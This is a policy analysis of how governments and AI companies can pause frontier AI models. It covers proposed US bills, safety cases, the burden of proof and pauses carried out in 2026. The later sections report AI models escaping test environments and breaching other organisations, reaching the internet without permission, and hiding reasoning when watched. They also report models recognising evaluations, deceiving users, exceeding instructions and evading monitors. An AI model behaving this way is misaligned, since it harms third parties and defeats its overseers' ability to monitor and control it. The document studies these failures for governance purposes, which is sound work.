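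Competition law is a problem for any pause that relies on agreements between companies. American and European law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause is such an agreement, whatever its motive. A vote among developers on when to resume might raise the same concern. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that each company could instead sign its own contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. This may not solve the problem, because American courts have sometimes treated matching contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among the competitors who signed them. A limited legal exemption would be safer, and the paper notes that other industries have received them. A government order would be safer still, because a company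 that obeys one has not made an agreement with its rivals.

### Five American designs

Several proposals for such orders are before Congress, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take.

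Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, but it is not formally before Congress. Politico revealed the draft on October 16. Under the bill, the government could stop the release or use of a model only when there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that caused over $1 billion in damage or killed or badly injured more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about any imminent risk of these kinds within 72 hours.

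Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, and it went to two House committees. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, with the option of another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. The bill goes further than the June executive order, under which developers give access voluntarily.

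Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and that companies could challenge those decisions in court. It would also create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still debating how much power to give the government. One option was to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported that the senators might introduce the bill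 that month, but news coverage in mid-October still described it as a draft.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a covered system without doing so, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

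The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed provision of the five for ordering a pause. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same scale of harm as Anthropic's draft, but also counts chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing there in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

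| Design | Status | What it could stop | Who decides | Grounds for a stop | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, October 2026 | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The model stays available |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees since November 2026 | First release, and deployment after major changes | NSA, through its recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological risks found in the review | The developer may release once the deadline passes |
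| Bipartisan Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, no published text | Release | The government, subject to court challenge | The model is unsafe (standard not public) | Not public |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | In Senate committee since September 2025 | Release outside the company, including open weights | Congress, through an automatic ban | The developer won't take part or hand over materials | No deadline, and a developer that has complied can apparently release |
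| FRONTIER Act | In House committee since July 2026 | Development, release or internal use | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, on the same scale of harm as Anthropic's draft | The model stays available, and any existing order eventually lapses |

All five deal with developers individually. An order under the FRONTIER Act must name the developer and the models it covers, so the Secretary would have to make a separate case against each rival with a similar model. Treating developers separately avoids the competition-law problem but doesn't achieve most of what coordinated pausing is meant to do.

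### One model under each design

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue. On day 0 it finishes a model, starts using it internally and schedules the public release for day 60. On day 10 an outside evaluator completes an assessment and concludes that the model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The developer disagrees and wants to release on time.

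Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have until day 13 to tell the Commerce Department if it considered the risk imminent. The department would then have to persuade a judge before day 60. On day 13, the company could argue that the danger isn't near, because the public can't use the model yet. That argument would be much weaker on day 59, but the judge would then have one day to decide. A judge might well accept that a scheduled release is a near-term danger, but the bill would be stronger if it said so.

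The FRONTIER Act would be faster. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on day 14 that took effect on delivery and also covered internal use. Normally the company would first get a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent to wait. The provisional order would expire by day 59, one day before the planned release. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order by then. A final order issued on day 59 would last until day 149, and each renewal of up to 90 days would need a new finding.

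Suppose the NSA received the model on day 0 under the American AI Security Act and used all 60 days. If it recommended a better classifier, the company would generally have to add one before release. If the NSA had not finished, the company could release the model on day 60, even though an evaluator had flagged it seven weeks earlier. As the bill has been reported, internal use could continue throughout.

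The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create a strong detector with hardly any power to pause. If a company handed over everything and the Energy Department's testers confirmed the danger in a formal report, nothing in the bill would prevent the release, because the ban applies only to developers that don't take part or that withhold materials. Even a company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, while earning about $55 million a day. The bill's sponsors mainly wanted evidence on which Congress could base permanent rules, and the Energy Department would have to recommend such rules within 360 days.

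The Senate draft would let the government block the model's release and let the company sue. The senators have not said publicly whether the model would stay off the market during the lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay off unless the court decided otherwise.

The results change if the evaluator finds that the model keeps escaping from its test environment. The NSA's review, as reported, doesn't cover loss of control itself, so the escapes would count only as evidence of cyber risk. Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act cover models that evade control, but only where there is a risk of harm on the scale they specify. The Hugging Face breach did little damage, so an official could have stopped the model behind it only by arguing that the next escape might be far worse. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the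 government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right for loss of control, because once the danger is plainly imminent, an order to the developer may no longer stop the model.

### When a deadline passes

The American AI Security Act's default protects developers from a slow government, which might otherwise block a model by never finishing its review. But it also makes safety depend on the NSA's staffing. If the agency could run two reviews at a time and each took 60 days, it would complete about 12 a year. If five developers each submitted four versions a year, 8 of the 20 could be released without a completed review. A developer might benefit from submitting a worrying model when the agency was busiest.

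The opposite default would hold every model until the agency approved it. A backlog could then not let a dangerous model through, but a government that disliked a company could block its products without giving a reason or issuing a decision that a court could review. This default would also amount to licensing, which burdens harmless models.

A better rule would depend on whether the developer can undo the release. If the reviewers missed their deadline, the developer could offer the model through its own interface, where it could still withdraw access, but would have to keep the weights private until the review was complete. The 60 days should start only when the developer has provided everything the reviewers need. Otherwise a company could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

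Pause orders under the FRONTIER Act expire by default, so a pause can't continue just because the government forgot about it or found it convenient. But if a company asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary must decide within 30 days and can't issue a final order before doing so. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order could lapse on day 45, however dangerous the model was. The Secretary could then issue a new provisional order on the same activity only if the facts were materially different. A short automatic extension while a decision was overdue would fix this, as long as a court could end the extension.

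### Speed against protection from misuse

The value of speed depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose that half of the $20 billion company's revenue comes from the suspect model. A mistaken ten-day pause would then put about $270 million of sales at risk. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the pause is worth that price only if the harm has more than about a 27% chance of happening in those ten days. For a pandemic that would do $1 trillion in damage, a chance of 0.03% is enough. (These estimates leave out customers' losses and count some sales that would only be delayed.) A threshold of $1 billion or 50 victims treats these two cases alike. A law could instead let officials act on weaker evidence as the possible harm grows.

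There are also good reasons to slow officials down. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the June restrictions on Anthropic's models ad hoc and an example of the uncertainty that arises without a clear law. The administration that ordered them had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This doesn't show that the order was retaliation, and Amazon's researchers had found a real weakness. But when an official can stop a product without publishing a reason, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

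Anthropic's draft would require a judge's order for every stop and bar all other agencies from suspending a model. The company has an obvious interest in that rule because it was subject to a suspension in June. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's order need not be slow, since American courts can already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days. The draft would lose much of its disadvantage if the Commerce Department could get such an order on preliminary evidence.

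The FRONTIER Act relies on checks that come after the stop. An order must describe the danger and state the criteria for lifting the order. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the company the information behind it. These are better protections than Anthropic had in June. However, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. An 18-day stop like the one in June could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence. The bill also bars the rest of the government, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as export control.

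Politics can also prevent a stop that ought to happen. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN reported. Under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, a stop happens only if the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, decides to act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to respond to a warning. Judges and hearings don't help if the department does nothing, because there is no order to review.

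The most promising design is a short automatic pause that only a judge can extend. An evaluator's finding of imminent danger could block release for, say, ten days, unless the Secretary gave written reasons for allowing it. This would limit the damage from a politically motivated order to ten days and force an official who didn't want a pause to defend inaction in public. It would also give evaluators more power, which would make companies' freedom to choose their own evaluators a much bigger problem than it is now.

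## Showing that a paused system is safe

A developer under a pause order needs to know what would end the pause, and "until the model is safe" is too vague. The developer could show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards stop people from using the ability, or that the model would not misuse it even if it had the chance. These arguments need different evidence and fail in different circumstances.

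### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

The simplest argument that a paused system is safe is that it lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model could help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had ruled out the more dangerous ability in an earlier model. This argument doesn't depend on safeguards, so it can still hold after the weights are published, unless someone then trains the ability into the model. But developers usually pause a model because a test suggests it has the ability, so they can make this argument only if the test was wrong or retraining has removed the ability. Good evidence that an ability is absent is also getting scarce. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic shows no sign of replacing the autonomy tests its models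 have outgrown and is "going on vibes".

For known weapons, Anthropic relied on safeguards, and gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5. The evidence that safeguards work comes mainly from people trying to break them. A safety argument based on safeguards holds only while the developer hosts the model and no one has found a way around them.

Trust in the model itself is the hardest to establish. Developers need this trust most when the risk is loss of control, because a model that can break into other people's computers may also be able to escape its own restrictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument for this trust into eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if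 they do have one, so much depends on the misalignment not existing.

Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, its work with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they might justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of being misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to look good if the model is aligned. Four independent lines would cut the chance to about 0.3%. If one hidden problem could make all four look good, such as the model recognising when it is being tested, they would count as one line and the chance would still be about 8%. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations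 of its argument.

### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

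Suppose a developer pauses a model's release because the model completed a long simulated attack on a company network. The model clearly has this ability, so the developer bases its case for release mainly on safeguards. It claims that offering the model through the developer's own interface for six months won't make a catastrophic cyberattack appreciably more likely, and it supports this with four narrower claims.

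| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get past the refusals and the classifier | Outside red-teamers made 600 separate attempts and none succeeded | Real attackers are more skilled or more patient |
| Staff will cut off anyone who does get past before they finish an attack | Monitors caught 97 of 100 staged attacks in time | Attackers split the work across many accounts |
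| Nobody can steal the weights | Security specialists tried to break in and failed | A flaw in a supplier's software |
| The model won't attack anything on its own initiative | It behaved well in realistic tasks and in replays of past incidents | It recognised that it was in a test |

The refusals and the monitoring back each other up, but anyone who stole the weights could avoid both. A reviewer should therefore worry most about the claim that nobody can steal the weights. Publishing them would have the same effect as a theft, so this safety case would be useless for an open release.

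The red-team result also doesn't rule out successful attacks. When 600 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of attempts to get an upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, 50 of 10,000 attempts by the public would succeed, and monitoring that misses 3% of attacks would let one or two through. If the developer offered the model only to vetted security teams, and they made 500 attempts, the expected number of undetected successes would fall below 0.1. These estimates assume that the two safeguards fail independently, but someone who can beat the classifier is probably also better than average at avoiding the monitors.

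OpenAI used evidence of this kind on a smaller scale in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI added a monitor that could halt a session, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, and then restored limited access. The replays are good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the problems it knew about, but much weaker evidence about new failures like those that led to the pause.

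### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that after all the tests, reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Neither side will be able to prove its case, so the model will go on sale if the government must prove danger and stay paused if the developer must prove safety.

Once a pause has begun, it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proving that the model is safe. The developer has the training records and the engineers, and it can design the missing experiment. It also has a reason to run that experiment quickly if it can't earn money from the model until then. If the government had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from not examining its model closely. The government should have to justify starting a pause, though, because a company shouldn't lose its product on mere suspicion.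 The FRONTIER Act's rules for pause orders divide the burden roughly this way.

OpenAI already uses a strict version of this rule for its own monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A mistaken pause may waste only a few hours of work, so the rule is easier to accept here than it would be for a finished product with millions of customers.

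A burden of proof means little if the developer also chooses what it has to prove. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted to make these weapons. Now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-class human expertise. Zvi considers this strictly harder to reach, and therefore a weakening of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may have had a sound scientific reason, and it did publish the change. But Opus 5.5 passed under a threshold that its own developer wrote, and a public regime should have someone other than the developer set the threshold.

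OpenAI's rule has a different weakness, because the word "sufficiently" leaves the standard of proof to whoever interprets it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

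### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Medicines regulators have used a system of this kind for decades. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls it approval regulation. A regulator requires a company to run experiments on a new product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell all or part of it. The system needs both the experiments and the regulator's power to veto. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself, which gives the company a reason to test more. The company also has a reason to behave well because it will need the regulator's approval for its next product.

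The regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a harmful product through, which Carpenter calls a Type II error. This becomes more likely if the law covers so many AI models that inspectors can't examine each one properly, or so few that dangerous models escape review. The opposite mistake is to hold back a good product, such as a model that would have helped hospitals find security holes before criminals did. Its victims are harder to identify, because nobody knows which attacks the model would have prevented. A regulator blamed only for visible disasters will tend to wait too long to approve products.

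The two mistakes can be compared by their expected costs. If a delay costs $1 billion and has a probability p of averting a $200 billion harm, its expected benefit is p × $200 billion, which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.5%. Harm on that scale is realistic in the cases that worry developers most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

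Here p is the chance that the model would cause the harm if released now, multiplied by the chance that the delay would prevent it, so it can be much lower than the chance that the model is dangerous. If the two chances are 4% and 25%, p is 1% and the delay is worth $2 billion. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the delay might have only a 10% chance of preventing the harm. Then p is 0.4%, and the delay costs more than it is worth.

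A developer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose each month of delay costs $1 billion, and work on safeguards cuts the risk from 4% to 2.5% in the first month, to 1.9% in the second and to 1.6% in the third. That work reduces expected harm by $3 billion, $1.2 billion and $0.6 billion, so the third month isn't worth its cost. But the remaining 1.9% risk is still an expected loss of $3.8 billion, so releasing the model after two months makes sense only if the model is worth more than that to society as a whole. The company will probably make a different calculation, because it pays for the delay while other people would suffer most of the harm.

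In practice, nobody knows p. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong and can estimate how likely it is. For instance, they know to look for liver damage and have plenty of data on how often it happens. Carpenter points out that medicine took a century or more to reach this point. Frontier AI may pose some harms that people can list but can't assign probabilities to, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter suggests that imagining possible failures may be at least as important as estimating their probabilities. The tests are also unreliable, and there are no past cases to help estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

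Experts therefore have to rely on broader beliefs about how AI will develop, and these differ widely. In a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei argued that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Zvi replied that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" and that he could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely. In the example, the delay would be worth $200 million to someone who puts p at 0.1% and $10 billion to someone who puts it at 5%. More testing may not narrow these differences, because experts also disagree about how much the tests reveal.

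A regime can still use the rule without an agreed estimate by asking the developer to show that p is below 0.5%. This standard is demanding, since the 600 failed attacks in the worked case would only just put the success rate of a single attempt below that figure, and only if the red team resembled real attackers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but calls such cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

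*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest public account of the procedure from outside OpenAI. The team running the training writes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone else writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently, and the team has to answer it. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI would start pausing every run the case covers.

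The dissent and the individual vetoes are valuable because one sceptic can stop a run. However, all three people with a veto work for OpenAI. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and doubts that even the whole procedure would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, and don't cover internal or external deployment.

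OpenAI had partly filled that gap by November. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release. Its internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review or oversee these decisions, so an outsider can't assume that anyone independent has examined a particular decision.

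Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. For the first level, they would mainly have to show that they can monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare these scores and that they don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

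In the summary of its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic cites outside testing for only one of its main findings on catastrophic risk.

| Anthropic's finding | Outside support cited in the summary |
|---|---|
| The model can't help enough with novel biological or chemical weapons to reach the higher threshold | None |
| The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and hasn't caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development | External testing gave consistent results |
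| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | None |
| The cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 | None |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the external evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) studied the model's effect on AI research, using five tasks over 10 business days. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, and METR's summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. METR worked without payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic had a chance to edit the text first.

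This evidence is useful, but it confirms much less than "tested before release by external evaluators" might suggest, and it can go out of date quickly. In November, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. That doesn't contradict the September finding, since AI may not have caused all of the speed-up, but it makes the finding harder to rely on. If Opus 5.5 had been under a pause order, a regulator would have had to take Anthropic's word for most of the release condition.

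### When nobody can show safety

Sometimes a developer will fail to show that a model is safe, however long the developer tries. If the pause covers only that model, it can end when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and exceeded its instructions, but the company hoped to train better models from the same base. Replacing a model won't end the pause if it covers a whole kind of AI and every replacement has the same problem.

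OpenAI has accepted a condition of this broader kind for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". This condition has no deadline and may never be met.

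One view is that an endless pause is the rule working as intended. A bridge that can't pass its load test stays closed, even if the engineers have run out of ideas. Zvi quotes Sean Heelan making a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Heelan says laboratories should guarantee that their training won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that is hard, it is the laboratories' problem. Zvi himself would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but he sees unlimited damage as a different matter. The distinction is sensible, because a company can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that bankrupts it or kills them.

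The opposing view is that a pause is effectively a ban if its release condition can't be met. Legislators might vote for a temporary, evidence-based pause without agreeing to prohibit the technology. Officials could deliberately make the condition impossible by demanding proof that no harm will ever occur. Patients, businesses and security teams would lose more the longer they went without whatever the technology could have offered, and a less careful country might build it anyway. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Zvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part, which would show how much of the objection is about rivals rather than about losing the technology.

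The delay-cost rule changes the question in this dispute without settling it. A delay averts harm only if something improves in the meantime, such as the safeguards, the tests or society's defences. If nothing improves, releasing the model a year later carries the same risk. The choice is then between accepting the risk and giving up the technology for good, so the harm must be weighed against the technology's entire value. For a product worth $30 billion, a 5% chance of $200 billion in damage might be acceptable, since the expected loss is $10 billion, but a 5% chance of $5 trillion in damage would not be, since the expected loss is $250 billion.

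The ban objection is right about conditions that nobody could meet even in principle. A regulator should be able to describe in advance at least one set of results that would end the pause, and should allow narrower uses when the evidence supports those but not a full release. If the regulator can describe such results and developers still fail to produce them, the pause should continue, because their failure is evidence about the technology. After a fixed period, perhaps two years, the legislature should have to vote on whether to keep the condition, change it or replace it with an explicit ban. The pause should stay in force until the legislature decides, so that a deadlock doesn't release the technology by accident. OpenAI's statement on recursive self-improvement would likewise make the decision depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on human control.

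## Pauses that AI companies have carried out

Nearly every pause in frontier AI work so far has been a company's own decision. The first ones only delayed releases. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude but held it back for internal safety testing. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway.

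In February 2025 Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its safety staff feared the model could help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei ordered the delay while closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The case had all four parts of the mechanism, since a written policy already required Anthropic to weaken or postpone a model that crossed the threshold before its safeguards were ready. But because the results were favorable to the company, the case doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited if they hadn't been.

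Companies also paused training in 2026, and that year's pauses can serve as unplanned pilots of detection and pause. In the table, Astra is OpenAI's flagship line of models, and pretraining is the first stage of training.

| Pause | Detector | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ends it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face's disclosure of a breach, then OpenAI's tests of Astra | None known for the breach; the Critical cyber threshold for Astra | Research runs with code or internet tools; some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for models meant for release; until August 28 for the largest run | New security requirements written by OpenAI | Of the incident, but none known of the restart |
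| OpenAI, September | Automated monitoring | An alert rule for single runs; none known for the wider pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI's view that its repairs were enough | METR and Redwood found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | None known | Public release | Permanent for this model | OpenAI released a successor | None known |
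| Anthropic, August | A review that found breaches of three organisations | None known | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's decision | None known |
| Anthropic, next model | None (a precaution) | None | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | None known |
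| Anthropic, releases | Anthropic's assessment of its misuse safeguards | None known | General release of some new frontier models | Still in force on November 30 | Better detection and prevention of misuse | None known |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | None needed | End of training for any model that advances the frontier | Use of the model to make its successors more capable | 14 days | The time runs out | None known |

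### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's August pause

In July, several OpenAI models left their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incidents mainly to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that only its own staff used, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

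Detection therefore failed at the company that most needed it. OpenAI had monitoring, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which the company considered the highest risks. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. A power to pause was of no use during the attack because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

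Once OpenAI knew, it stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its products stayed available throughout, and OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

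A second concern arose on August 7, when the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It is also the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to keeping an if-then commitment, because the threshold existed beforehand and applied during development, and OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for proof. Many Astra training and evaluation runs stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

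The release condition was weaker. OpenAI wrote its new requirements for isolation and monitoring during the pause and decided for itself that the large run could restart on August 28, so outsiders had no earlier standard against which to check the restart. The requirements do seem to have been demanding. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen something less demanding.

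OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half of their tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. OpenAI had more encouraging evidence from a new test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

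The two findings are compatible. If Astra had recognised half of the runs as tests and misbehaved in the others as often as Sol, OpenAI would have measured a misbehaviour rate of about 24%. A result of 0% therefore suggests a real improvement, unless this test was unusually easy for Astra to recognise, which is possible because it copied an incident that had been in the news for weeks. The testers' doubts should have counted for more under a rule requiring OpenAI to prove safety, but OpenAI was not subject to such a rule.

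### OpenAI's second pause and the model it shelved

The September pause began with a much smaller incident. On September 20, a research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it got onto the internet to consult an outside chatbot without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed and staff were confused about what had happened.

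Detection had improved from days to minutes since July, but the ability to pause had not improved as much. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts applied to this one, staff took about five times as long as allowed. The delay did no harm here, since the query didn't identify the person, but an agent attacking another company could do a great deal of harm in two hours.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it tested its defences by giving teams of AI agents code and hints and asking them to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed on October 1. It said agents had no route to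 the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that was harder to exploit.

This was better evidence for a restart than OpenAI had offered in August, because the attackers had a real chance of proving the defences inadequate. However, OpenAI ran the exercise and judged the result itself. It announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not object beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review they did earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had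 not verified this. Any release condition could, with little extra work, also require the people who found the flaws to check the repairs.

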